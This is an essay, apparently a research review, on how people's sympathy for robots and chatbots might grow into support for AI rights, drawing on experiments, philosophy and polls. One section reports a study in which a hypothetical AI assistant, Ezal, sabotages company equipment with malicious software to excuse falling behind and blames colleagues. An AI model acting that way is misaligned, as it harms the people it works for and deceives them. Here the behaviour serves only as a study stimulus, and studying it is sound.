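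The third experiment, with 741 people, described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth repeated this with 1,451 people and removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the materials. In both, the sentience description again raised the rating of Corion's mind much more than the autonomy description did. Only autonomy made AI seem more harmful. Sentience raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

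Moral concern was lowest when Corion had neither autonomy nor sentience. In the largest experiment, concern was not significantly higher when it had both than when it had just one. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increased moral concern more than autonomy did, but their results support this only weakly. Autonomy had the larger effect in the first two experiments, sentience had the larger effect in the third, and the two effects were similar in the fourth. The researchers' combined analysis found a larger average effect for sentience, but it pooled moral concern with mind ratings, which sentience affected far more than autonomy did.

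The researchers stipulated that a chatbot feels pleasure in a breeze, but readers of a petition can disbelieve such a claim. A real campaign message would therefore probably change general attitudes less than these descriptions did.

### When one machine misbehaves

People's judgements of one machine can spread to other machines more strongly when that machine does something wrong. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had participants read about a human or AI assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind, and got its colleagues into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job.

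In the first study, with about 720 people, the AI was a chatbot. Those who read about it committing sabotage rated the moral patiency of chatbot assistants in general (how much they deserve moral concern) at 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.82 among those who read the neutral version. When the saboteur was human, the rating for human assistants was lower by nearly the same amount, at 5.53 compared with 5.89.

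The second study, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans. The results were:

| Moral patiency of | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, when an AI | 4.89 | 3.64 |
| AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Ezal, when a human | 6.45 | 4.76 |
| Humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 (not a significant fall) |

The drop for AIs in general was half as large as the drop for Ezal. So participants thought other AIs deserved less concern because of what one assistant did, but they didn't think the same of humans in general because of what a human saboteur did. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much more alike than humans. They cite earlier research in which people also generalised more from an algorithm's mistakes in running welfare programmes than from a human official's.

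This is good evidence that people's attitudes toward one AI can spread to the rest. The clip of a humanoid robot kicking a child could therefore lower moral concern for chatbots, though Ezal's sabotage was deliberate and the robot's kick probably wasn't.

Pity for one AI may not spread to others in the way that distrust does. If people generalise because all AIs look alike to them, sympathy for a kicked robot should extend to ChatGPT too. But they may generalise from bad conduct because it warns them of a danger. One assistant's sabotage is a reason to be wary of the next assistant, whereas a kick to Spot is no evidence of whether ChatGPT can be hurt. The Corion experiments suggest that favourable information does spread, but they tested information about a machine's abilities rather than its treatment by people.

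The missing experiment would show some people a robot being kicked and others the same robot left alone, then ask both groups about chatbots. Küster and colleagues asked viewers of Spot and Atlas about AI in general, but combined the harmed and unharmed robots in that analysis. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) lists a project on spillover in interactions with robots in Japan among the current work of the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds. Researchers at the institute also worked on the map, the conjoint experiment and the studies of Corion and Ezal. Most of the evidence on this step therefore comes from one group of collaborators, and independent replications would help.

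### The protests over GPT-4o

Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025 and again in 2026. They may have wanted the product back without thinking that its withdrawal wronged the model, so their support for a system with no body doesn't necessarily mean they had taken the third step.

It is safer to count the protests over GPT-4o as demands for access than as demands for protection. Everyone who wanted the model back was asking for access, and only some can have been asking for protection as well. If OpenAI had offered to store GPT-4o permanently but let nobody use it, a protester who feared for the model's existence might have accepted, but the offer would have done nothing for one who missed a companion or a familiar tool. There is no evidence of how many protesters would have accepted. UFAIR's petition clearly demanded protection, but few people signed it.

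Wanting a chatbot's company is also different from thinking that it can be wronged, although both may come from believing that it has a mind or feelings. Banks and Li told half the participants that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half that there was no mind or emotion behind it. The first group saw somewhat more potential for a close bond with Jackie, but no more potential for Jackie to inspire or enrich them. People who already believed that AI could feel also saw more potential for a bond.

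These results are tentative. The sample was tiny, and the participants' own descriptions of Jackie hardly differed between the groups, so they may not have absorbed the message. Banks and Li also didn't ask whether it would be wrong to delete Jackie. Still, if believing a chatbot has feelings makes it better company, some GPT-4o users may have wanted both to keep talking to it and to protect it.

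Even sincere concern for GPT-4o wouldn't show that caring about one machine leads people to care about others. A user who grieves for one model and won't accept a replacement is attached to that particular model, much as someone can love her own dog without caring about dogs in general.

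## Pronouns, names and stories

Someone attached to a chatbot may name it, as UFAIR's founder did when he called ChatGPT Maya, and may start to call it "he" or "she". If such wording makes people care more about a machine, campaigners could easily use it by naming the robots in their videos and pressing newspapers to stop calling robots "it".

Calling a machine "he", "she", "they" or "who" may raise the standing people give it, or may only reflect the standing they already give it. Both could also be true, with the words and the standing reinforcing each other. A campaign that uses pronouns to change views depends on the first effect. If pronouns only reflect existing views, persuading a newspaper to call Spot "she" wouldn't change its readers' opinions, though counting pronouns in YouTube comments would be a useful way to measure what people think.

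### From a pronoun to moral concern

The argument for the causal claim has three premises:

1. Pronouns sort the world into persons and things.
2. Repeatedly using or hearing a personal pronoun makes people see a machine as more of a person.
3. People feel more moral concern for what they see as a person.

The third premise has the most support. Humanlike features raised moral concern in the conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues, though pronouns weren't among those features.

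The first premise is only roughly true, even in English. People call a dog "he" and sometimes call a baby "it", although they think the baby matters more. A company is called "it" but has many legal rights. French speakers call a table *elle*, the word they also use for a woman, without thinking that tables are people. So the argument applies mainly to languages like English, where speakers can choose between "it" and "she" for the same machine.

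Mark Coeckelbergh, one of the philosophers behind relational ethics, defended something like the second premise in 2011. *I'm Not a Girl*, by Mueller, Yasuda and Jackson, quotes his view that talk about robots "interprets and co-shapes" people's relations with them. He rejected both the idea that language only mirrors existing relations and the idea that people can create a relation just by declaring it. In his account, people always experience a robot through some vocabulary. That vocabulary may treat it as a thing or as a "quasi-other", which seems to be more than an object but less than a subject.

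Coeckelbergh thought that as robots become more sociable, people move from calling them "it" to "he" or "she", and then to addressing them as "you". His example was a nursing-home resident who said to a robotic doll, "I love you. Do you love me?" The resident spoke this way because of how the doll seemed, but speaking this way also created an expectation that the doll would answer, which became part of the relationship. His account therefore supports both claims about wording.

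Coeckelbergh argued that declaring a person and a robot married would be empty unless people already experienced the relationship as something like love, and he said much the same about declaring robot rights. On this view, there are limits to what a campaign could achieve. If a newspaper started calling a warehouse robot "she", for example, that would change little unless readers already saw the robot as someone.

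Sailors have long called ships "she" without granting them rights or thinking that a ship can be wronged. This counts against the claim that pronouns lead people to attribute moral standing, and against the claim that pronouns show they already do. A defender of these claims could reply that "she" is a fixed convention for ships, which speakers hardly notice, and that ships don't talk back. But that would mean the pronoun works only alongside other cues, such as conversation, and the conversation might account for the whole effect.

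Repeated use could even lower a robot's standing. *Language and Robots*, a commentary on Coeckelbergh's argument, proposes that popular stories lead people to expect humanlike robots, but that talking with real ones gradually teaches them that robots are merely machines. Coeckelbergh (2022) answered this and five other commentaries in *Response*, and described the notion of a quasi-other as "dangerously indeterminate". The notion doesn't specify how much a quasi-other matters, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about rights from it.

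### Experiments on the pronoun alone

Very few experiments seem to change only the pronoun. Coeckelbergh suggested an experiment in which the instructor would call a robot "he" or "she", or give it a name, while a control group would hear "it" and the robot's factory name. If the name and the pronoun changed together, researchers couldn't tell which had made the difference.

Mueller and colleagues designed a cleaner test. A robot introduces itself by name and either gives its pronouns as "they" or "it" or doesn't mention pronouns. They expected "they" to make people see the robot as more human and give it greater moral status. Their paper describes the plan and its problems, but reports no results.

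They left out "he" and "she" partly to need fewer participants and partly to separate personhood from gender. "She" implies that the robot is both a person and female, so if people then thought the robot more capable of feeling, the reason might be a stereotype about women. Experiments on robot gender don't solve this problem. Those reviewed in *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022) used cues to make robots seem male, female or neutral, but comparing a male robot with a female one doesn't show whether either has more standing than an "it".

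Calling a robot "they" has its own complications. Mueller and colleagues point out that participants might think the robot is nonbinary, has an unknown gender, has a gender specific to robots, or has no gender. Television has also linked nonbinary characters with machines, as with Janet, the AI in *The Good Place* who keeps telling people "I'm not a girl". Participants who have absorbed dehumanising talk about nonbinary people might give a robot called "they" less standing, which could hide a real effect of personhood.

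A full test would need five versions, using "he", "she", "they", "it" and no pronoun. If all three personal pronouns raised the robot's standing by about the same amount compared with "it", the cause would probably be personhood. If only "she" raised it, the cause would probably be gender.

Research on humanlike wording in general may not help much in judging the effect of pronouns. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) looks for verbs, as in "the AI thinks", and for phrases that present an AI as acting by itself. Verbs and pronouns can vary separately, as in "it thinks" and "she is switched off", so an effect of verbs wouldn't establish an effect of pronouns.

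### Frank and the object

The evidence on names and backstories is better. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), 101 people watched a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, which either moved around or stayed still. The experimenter then put the robot on a board, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike the robot.

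Before this, about a third of the participants read that "Frank" was friendly and easily distracted, that he liked to play, and that his favourite colour was red. The experimenter told them to strike "Frank". Another third read that "this object" had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had been "behaving oddly ever since". The experimenter told them to strike "the object". The rest read nothing. The researchers timed how long people hesitated, and counted a refusal as one second more than the longest hesitation.

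One story gave the object a name (Frank), a personality and the pronoun "he", while the other called it "it" and gave it a history. People hesitated for 5.44 seconds on average before striking Frank, 6.06 seconds before striking the object with a history, and 3.53 seconds when there was no story. The difference between the two stories was not significant. The experiment gives no sign that the name or the pronoun made people hesitate longer, but with only about 34 people per story, it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also couldn't have separated the effects of the name and the pronoun, because the Frank story changed both at once.

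Even the effect of having a story is less certain than it looks. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look only for an effect in the predicted direction, and each story barely passed (p values of about .045 and .047). A test that allowed for an effect in either direction would have roughly doubled those values, and neither would have been significant. The clearest difference appeared when Darling and colleagues combined the two stories and looked separately at still and moving robots:

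| Average hesitation (seconds) | No story | Either story |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stayed still | 2.58 | 6.45 |
| Robot moved | 4.44 | 5.05 |

The difference was significant only for the still robot. The researchers suggest that the stories may have led people to expect more of the Hexbug than they saw when it moved, or that people who dislike insects may have reacted differently. The result is a problem for campaigners because the robots in viral videos are usually moving.

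Sympathy is a plausible part of the explanation for the hesitation, at least for some people. Participants who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.39 seconds on average, compared with 3.55 for those who scored low. When the robot was still, people with more empathic concern tended to hesitate longer if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12). Participants might also have hesitated because it was strange to be told to hit something they had just read about, or because a robot behaving oddly made them wary.

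One participant spoke of "sympathy with him" after reading the robot's profile. The participant may have said "him" because the story made the robot seem like someone, or may just have repeated the story's pronoun. The experiment measured a few seconds of hesitation and included no questions about rights.

### Stories without a name

A description can change how people see a robot's mind, even without a pronoun like "she". Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, found that people thought robots with a social purpose were more capable of emotion than robots with an economic one, but no more capable of thought. This fits the Corion experiments, in which describing an assistant as sentient raised ratings of its mind. A campaign could therefore be more persuasive if it said that a robot keeps lonely people company than if it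 called the robot "she".

These effects may depend on how people meet the robot. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) tested descriptions that presented robots as having more or less of a mind. The descriptions influenced how much of a mind people attributed to the robot in two virtual experiments, but not in a third with a real robot. The researchers think this was mainly because people met the robot in person. Campaigners mostly reach people through screens, so the virtual experiments may be the better guide, but the effect might fade once those people encounter real robots, such as delivery robots on their street.

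Stories can also make people care less about robots. In one experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people who read that robots were dying from hazardous work felt less moral concern for them than people in two control conditions, one of which also involved death. The story accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in concern. It also made the robots seem less able to comprehend harm, and the researchers suggest that people deny that robots have this ability in order to feel better about giving them unpleasant jobs.

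The robots in that experiment were perfectly humanlike, but their appearance didn't protect them. A campaign that publicised robots destroyed while clearing mines, for example, might give viewers a reason to decide that robots don't mind being destroyed. The two kinds of story may have had different effects because the hazardous work benefits people, whereas nobody needed Dr Richardson to stab George.

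### How people refer to Pepper and Alexa

Studies of the words people use for robots provide the weakest evidence that wording changes views, because nobody assigned the words at random. People who call a robot "she" may think more highly of it because of the word, or may have chosen the word because they already thought highly of it.

*What Pronouns for Pepper?* (Seaborn and Frank, 2022) reviewed 75 studies of Pepper, a humanoid robot of ambiguous gender, to see how researchers and participants gendered it, including through pronouns. The gendering was inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and there was little evidence that it was conscious. If researchers chose pronouns without much thought, a "he" in a research paper is weak evidence of what its author believes Pepper is.

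Seaborn and Frank also found some indication that researchers influenced how participants gendered the robot. This slightly supports the causal claim, since it suggests that one person's wording can affect another's. But a participant who starts calling Pepper "he" after hearing an experimenter do so may have changed only her vocabulary or her view of Pepper's gender, and may not think that Pepper matters any more than before.

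Companies have sometimes claimed that their voice assistants have no gender and aren't humanlike. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2021) compared such claims with the pronouns people use for the assistants, and found that users tend to personify and gender them. The researchers attribute this to the assistants' replies, which leave it ambiguous whether the speaker is human. If so, the product's design affects which pronouns people use, and any effect of the pronouns on users would be in addition to that.

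People who use personal pronouns for these assistants don't seem to grant them much moral standing. In the survey of 26 entities described earlier, people gave Alexa and Siri less moral patiency than ChatGPT, which doesn't have a human name. The two studies asked different people, and the assistants differ from ChatGPT in many other ways. Still, people may call Alexa "she" much as they call a ship "she", without seeing it as a person.

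### What journalists and developers should write

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose Stylebook guides many journalists, added a chapter on AI to it in August 2023, Fortune (2023) reported. Nicole Meir, announcing the guidance for the AP, wrote that journalists should avoid gendered pronouns and language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems. According to the entry reproduced in Associated Press' *AI*, this is because these systems have no thoughts or feelings but can give the impression that they do. The AP expanded the chapter in May 2026 with new entries on terms such as "AI agent", according to Roush (2026).

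The ban on gendered pronouns doesn't cover "they" or "who", which aren't gendered. A journalist could write "the chatbot who apologised" without breaking the ban, but the phrase would probably break the broader advice about human characteristics.

The main worry behind such rules is that human wording misleads users. In PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, the language writer Mignon Fogarty says AI output sounds so human that it is "really easy" to start thinking of these systems as sentient, and that writers shouldn't reinforce the mistake. She also advises against giving AI a human name. Users who believe a chatbot cares about them might, for example, trust its advice too much.

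This worry and campaigners' hopes both depend on pronouns changing what people believe. If the effect is small, banning "she" will protect few users and adopting it will win few supporters. Fogarty's own explanation begins with how human the output sounds, which a style rule for journalists can't change.

Anthropic also calls its chatbot Claude "it", but for a different reason. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, explains that the company uses "it" "in a special sense" for a new kind of entity, and doesn't mean to suggest that Claude is merely an object (quoted in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*). Anthropic says that this may not be the correct choice and that Claude may develop a preference for something else. The company wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the likelihood that Claude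 is a moral patient.

The AP and Anthropic both use "it" for AI, but they disagree about whether the question of AI feelings is settled. A reader who sees "it" in a news story can't tell which view the writer holds, and won't know the word's special sense unless she has read about Anthropic's constitution. This is further evidence that pronouns are a poor guide to the standing people give a machine.

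Calling an AI "it" doesn't prevent people from describing it in human terms. Anthropic deliberately uses human concepts for Claude because it expects Claude, having been trained on so much human text, to reason with them by default. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to this framing, including the constitution's references to Claude's "psychological security" and "sense of self", each of which attributes more of a mind to Claude than the pronoun "she" would.

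The argument for personal pronouns is that if nobody knows whether a system can feel, "it" could also mislead people, by making a possible moral patient easier to dismiss. "They" still suggests someone rather than something, so it isn't a neutral compromise. *Social Robots and Society* notes that some ethicists and roboticists think treating robots as if they had human qualities can be useful or fitting, while others regard this as a mistake that leads to deception.

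Coeckelbergh doubted the charge of deception because he thought it assumes that someone can establish, from outside any relationship with a robot, that the robot is really just a thing. He also pointed out that people talk to plants and cars without anybody thinking it immoral. *On Talkwithability. Communicative Affordances and Robotic Deception* defends a version of the charge that doesn't need this assumption: a robot deceives people when its signals invite a kind of interaction that it can't provide, and people can discover the gap through experience. By that standard, calling a chatbot "she" would mislead users, whether or not the chatbot can feel anything, if the pronoun led them to expect it to remember what they confided last week and it didn't.

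## Three reasons to condemn robot abuse, and which of them leads to rights

Campaigners could object to kicking a robot because the kick wrongs the robot, because it makes people crueller, or because it damages someone's property and disturbs the public. A person can believe all three, but only the first reason implies that anyone owes the robot anything.

### One kick and the laws against it

Suppose a man kicks over a delivery robot, a knee-high box on wheels, with somebody's dinner inside.

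If the kick wrongs the robot, the law should protect the robot from everyone, including the company that owns it. The law would apply in a locked warehouse as well as in the street, and a court might appoint someone to bring a claim on the robot's behalf. But anyone who proposes such a law has to argue that the robot can be wronged. The obvious argument is that it can feel, but nobody has shown that a delivery robot can feel anything.

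If robot abuse is wrong because it makes people crueller, the law should cover what Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, calls "sentient-like" robots, those that look and behave as if they could feel. He points out that this law would also apply to owners, just as people may not abuse their own dogs. It might not cover a box on wheels, but kicking the same box could become illegal if its maker gave it eyes and a whimper.

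Laws against damaging property deal with the kick more simply, but they would let the company kick its own robot. A public-order rule would apply because the violence upsets passers-by or the toppled robot blocks the pavement. Flattery mentions the legal scholar Kamil Mamak, who worries about the distress that public violence against robots causes but doesn't want to ban such violence in private.

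| Would the reason support a ban on this? | The robot is wronged | People become crueller | Property | Public order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger kicks the robot in the street | Yes | Only if it is lifelike | Yes | Yes |
| The company kicks its own robot in a warehouse | Yes | Only if it is lifelike | No | No |
| The company scraps a working robot | Possibly | Probably not | No | No |
| A stranger kicks a parking meter | No | No | Yes | Yes |

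It is hard to say whether a law against cruelty to lifelike robots would give them rights. Flattery calls such protections "indirect rights", but he uses "rights" for any protection that a society gives a being, even through an informal norm. A law on historic buildings can stop an owner from knocking down his own house, yet hardly anyone thinks that the house has rights, because the law protects it for the public's sake. The same would be true of a robot that the law protected only for people's sake.

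### Darling's argument, premise by premise

Kate Darling, who ran the workshop with the robot dinosaurs, made the best-known case for such a law. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), she asked whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, like the laws against animal abuse.

Her argument adapts one by the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant accepted that animals can feel, but he thought that only beings capable of governing themselves by reason have moral status, so people have no duties to animals. In his example, a man shoots a dog that can no longer work. The man doesn't wrong the dog, according to Kant, but he damages his own humanity, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Since this argument never relied on the dog's moral status, Darling could extend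 it to robots that feel nothing. It has four steps:

1. Lifelike robots trigger responses that people normally have to living things.
2. Abusing these robots dulls such responses, or gives people practice in cruelty.
3. People whom the abuse has changed in this way treat other people worse.
4. The law may forbid the abuse in order to prevent this.

The experiments on sympathy support the first premise reasonably well. Darling also describes stroking her robot dinosaur to make it feel better after a friend dangled it by its tail, even though she knew exactly what the toy was programmed to do.

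The philosopher Paula Sweeney accepts that people react to robots but doubts that abusing them changes anyone. People believe a yelping dog is in pain but explicitly believe a whimpering robot isn't, so smashing robots may not be practice for hurting things that feel. Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend more on how something behaves than on what they believe about it, as Darling's reaction to the dinosaur suggests. He argues that people who keep suppressing these reactions to robots may come to react less to humans too.

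Flattery's evidence shows that people have these reactions even when they don't believe the robot can feel, but not that suppressing the reactions toward robots weakens them toward people. Surgeons get used to cutting into flesh without becoming more willing to stab anyone, presumably because they learn when the ordinary reaction doesn't apply. Someone who smashes robots might learn to distinguish between robots and people in the same way.

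A ban on abusing robots could even make people treat each other worse, if violence towards lifelike robots is a healthy outlet. Darling told Charlie Brooker, who created the television series *Black Mirror*, that nobody knows whether it is, and Brooker finished her sentence with the alternative, that it "just trains people's cruelty muscles".

### Does cruelty to robots spread to people?

There is very little direct evidence that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans. In 2023 Flattery knew of no study showing this, and Darling had also acknowledged that research hadn't settled whether robots can change people's empathy. The most serious possible effect, assault, is almost impossible to test because no ethics committee would let researchers have volunteers batter robots for months. Researchers could still test milder effects, such as whether people are less willing to help a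 stranger just after abusing a robot.

In the meantime, both sides draw analogies with animal abuse and video games. People who abuse animals are more likely to abuse people. Darling notes that many American states require vets, doctors and social workers to report animal abuse, and that a report triggers a child-abuse investigation. But this policy makes sense even if hurting animals has no effect on how people treat children, because a lack of empathy could cause both kinds of abuse, which would make animal abuse a warning sign. Darling says the research is mixed on whether children who abuse animals become more violent.

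Flattery answers that abusing animals might entrench the lack of empathy that led to it. That is plausible, but it restates the causal premise without supporting it. The comparison also has a gap, because somebody who beats a dog has to disregard its pain, but somebody who beats a robot can tell himself, probably correctly, that it feels none.

The research on video games is not decisive either. According to Flattery, the American Psychological Association reported in 2020 that violent games were associated with more aggression and less empathy. Other studies found no link with aggression, and none has conclusively tied the games to real-world violence. Flattery expects robots to affect people more than characters on a screen do, because robots are physically present.

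Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes researchers on media violence as split into two camps that scorn each other. He concludes that an argument that depends on one camp being right will mostly persuade people who already agree with it. But he also notes that many roboticists who dismiss the worry hope that robots will educate people, which requires people to apply what they learn from a robot to the rest of their lives. If a robot pet can teach a child to look after a real one, it is hard to rule out that kicking the robot could also affect how she treats a real one.

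The worry that abusing robots encourages other cruelty is most plausible for children, who may be the most affected because their characters are still forming. In *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, an article in The Conversation that sets out both sides, Waycott, Barbosa Neves and Coghlan imagine a robot that staggers, tries to flee and asks bystanders for help when attacked. They think cruelty or kindness to such a robot could encourage the same behaviour towards beings that really feel, even among people who know the robot doesn't. Animals may be the most likely victims because the law protects them so little.

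Waycott and colleagues suggest that laws against cruelty to robots may be excessive in a liberal society, and they recommend monitoring how robots influence people. That seems about right, because the evidence supports rules for children's behaviour better than it supports a criminal offence. Darling says that she would stop her own child from kicking a robot dog. After parents complained that voice assistants were teaching children to bark orders, Google and Amazon added optional features that encourage children to ask politely, which didn't require giving the assistants a right to courtesy.

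### From a harmful habit to a law

Even proof that robot abuse makes people crueller wouldn't be enough to justify a law against it. Flattery observes that a ban on everything that makes people more likely to mistreat others would include having a third drink and working in stressful jobs such as policing. Legislators would also need to know how large the effect was and whether a less drastic measure would prevent it.

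As an alternative, Flattery proposes that if lifelike robots put people at risk by inviting abuse, companies could avoid making robots that seem to feel, except where the feature does enough good, as it might in a healthcare robot. Leaving the circuit board visible wouldn't be enough, because people react to a whimper even when they can see the wires. Someone convinced by Darling's argument might therefore campaign against making robots that whimper, which would leave no lifelike robots to protect.

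Darling also describes a route to laws protecting robots that doesn't depend on spillover. In the longer abstract of her paper, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Silicon Rights* (2012), she calls her analysis descriptive and says that such laws could fit into the legal system "given societal demand". In a passage that Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) quotes, she considers the possibility that society protects animals because people are attached to them, regardless of what the animals are capable of. If people became attached to robots in the same way, they might demand the same protection. She wrote in 2021 that laws on robots may follow emotional intuition whatever academics conclude.

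This route suits campaigners better, since they would only need enough people to want a law. Most of Darling's workshop participants didn't want one, but she compares them to people in the West during the early animal-rights movement, who agreed that cruelty felt wrong but resisted legal rules. That precedent offers campaigners limited encouragement, because animals can feel cruelty, and Flattery notes that animal-protection laws usually rest on the view that they can.

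### Cruelty as a vice

Robert Sparrow condemns robot abuse without relying on the claim that it spreads to people, and he finds arguments for robot rights even less plausible than that claim. He draws on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. He imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black, who speaks politely to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. Sparrow expects many people to find this racist and wrong, although neither robot feels anything. They don't need to predict that the man will go on to attack a person, because his behaviour already reveals something bad about him.

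Sparrow doesn't think that kindness to robots reveals anything good. He isn't inclined to praise someone who cuddles a robot dog every day and takes it for walks. He argues that a bungled attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopeless attempt to help someone is much less admirable than real help. He adds that virtue, unlike cruelty, requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A person with that wisdom would know that a robot can't benefit from a cuddle. Sparrow does allow that someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be showing genuine concern for dogs.

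Mark Coeckelbergh disputes this asymmetry in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021). According to *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026), one of his arguments is that vice needs practical wisdom too, because a person who wants to harm a robot has to know its weak points. But knowing where to hit something is closer to skill than to wisdom about what is worth doing, so Sparrow could accept that harming a robot takes this knowledge and keep his view.

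Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge as Sparrow does. They assigned each of 146 US adults to one of ten levels of behaviour, from very cruel to very kind, and gave them four short stories in which someone treated a robot that way. Participants rated that person's virtue on scales from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged about 3.1 for the cruellest behaviour and 7.9 for the kindest, almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5, so people seemed to praise kindness about as much as they condemned cruelty.

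The main analysis is less reliable than these averages. It compared virtue ratings with how permissible participants thought each act was, but answers to the three permissibility questions were barely consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.29, when researchers usually want at least 0.7). A survey also can't show that Sparrow is wrong about what deserves praise, but this one casts doubt on his impression, from presenting the idea at conferences, that his intuitions are reasonably widely shared.

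Sparrow's argument supports disapproval more readily than a law. At a talk that Zuckerman (2013) wrote up in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, Darling described a woman who had said she would happily torture a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person. Darling said yes. Tim Davies, an audience member, suggested that this was virtue ethics, whereas the law generally deals with the consequences of what people do. The man who kicked the delivery robot may have enjoyed imagining its pain or been annoyed that it was in his way. Only the first motive is cruel, but the consequence, a dinner spilled on the pavement, is the same for both.

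### The case against robot rights

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that robots should only be property. Flattery summarises her case as saying that treating robots like humans dehumanises humans and diverts care and limited resources to machines. Bryson accepts that people might one day build a robot that suffers. She concludes that designers shouldn't make robots that their owners would have moral obligations to. She could still condemn the man who kicked the delivery robot for vandalism.

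In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk go further and deny that robots are the kind of thing that could have rights. They see robots as artefacts through which people act on one another. They argue that the debate about robot rights distracts from the people these technologies already harm through biased systems, exploited labour and lost privacy. For the delivery robot, their view would mean asking about the pedestrians it films or the pay of the workers who look after it.

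Darling rejects the idea that people spend empathy "like video game coins", so that pity for robots leaves less for people. She points out that parents love a second child as much as the first, and cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino in which people with positive views of animal rights also tended to support welfare for the poor and universal healthcare. This is a fair answer to the worry about empathy, but not to the worry about resources, because a parliament that spends a month on a robot-cruelty bill can't spend that month on privacy. Darling could reply that her law is meant to protect people. But biased systems are harming people now, while the harm to people from robot abuse is still a guess.

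David Gunkel, one of the philosophers behind the relational view, questions whether we can be confident that robots are mere things. He doubts that anyone can observe the inner states that are supposed to matter and, according to Flattery, argues that words like "consciousness" have no settled meaning. These doubts are a good reason to leave open the possibility that a machine could be wronged. But they give little reason to think that a delivery robot is wronged today, and they don't affect the argument about resources.

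Gunkel also criticises Darling, for the opposite reason. He says that protecting robots for the sake of humans "remains thoroughly anthropocentric" and turns others into instruments. Flattery replies that Darling's argument assumes that robots have no moral status, so there is no "other" for anyone to misuse. He is right that Gunkel's objection doesn't refute the argument if we grant that assumption. But campaigners who want AI rights have a problem, because people can accept Darling's whole argument and still believe that robots are owed nothing. If they learn the argument from someone who presents robots as unfeeling, they may become surer of that.

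### Which messages could raise support for rights

A campaign gives people a reason to support AI rights if it persuades them that a machine can be wronged. The message "It may hurt when you kick it" gives such a reason directly. If a being can feel, it has a claim to consideration, and that is a reason to protect it by law. "Nobody knows whether it hurts" gives a reason that is weaker but easier to defend. Gunkel's relational view could also support a message, perhaps that a robot that has lived with a family for years has earned a place in it.

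Other messages could succeed completely without making AI rights any more popular. If everyone came to believe that people who kick robots go on to hurt people, they might pass a strict law against abusing lifelike robots, but they could consistently repeal it if a good study found no such link. "Only a bully kicks a robot" could make the abuse shameful without any law, and "that's somebody's property" could end the vandalism of delivery robots while everyone still saw them as equipment. *Do we love robots more than animals?*, an essay published by the RSPCA, a British animal charity, explores whether people's feelings for robots could help animals by making it harder to ignore how badly people treat creatures that can suffer. That message would succeed if readers treated animals better, even if they never thought about robots again.

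The petition that followed the "AI Torture Chamber" uses both kinds of message. Its argument from uncertainty could increase support for rights, but even if every reader accepted its warning that cruelty may come to seem normal, support for rights might not increase. We can't tell from a signature which argument persuaded the signer. Polls have the same problem. A parent who wants to stop children from kicking robots might say yes when asked whether robots should have a right to protection from cruelty, even if she thinks robots feel nothing. To find out whether she supports AI rights, a pollster would also have to ask whom she wants to protect.

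## How much support AI rights have

Hardly any pollsters have asked whom a law about robots should protect, but several have asked what an AI system would deserve if it could feel. Their surveys show how often moral concern turns into support for legal rights, which is the fourth step.

The fullest record of support for AI rights is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs in the United States. For the first wave, in late 2021, the polling company Ipsos recruited 1,232 adults to match the population on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). The second wave surveyed 1,169 adults in April and May 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023). That summer the institute added a one-off survey of 1,099 adults about AI safety and risk. A third main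 wave followed in late 2024. According to Pauketat, the institute ran another in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

Nearly all the AIMS questions about rights concern "sentient robots/AIs". Respondents read a definition of sentience that gave happiness and suffering as examples. They also read that "robots/AIs" included computer programs and virtual copies of human brains, and that these might exist now or in the future. So someone who agrees that sentient AIs deserve rights hasn't said whether Spot or ChatGPT deserves them.

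### From respect to legal rights

In the 2023 wave, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38 per cent supported granting them legal rights. At least 45 per cent of the people who favoured respect therefore did not support rights. Respect is a smaller commitment, since a person can respect a sentient robot just by being polite to it, while a legal right might stop her from switching it off.

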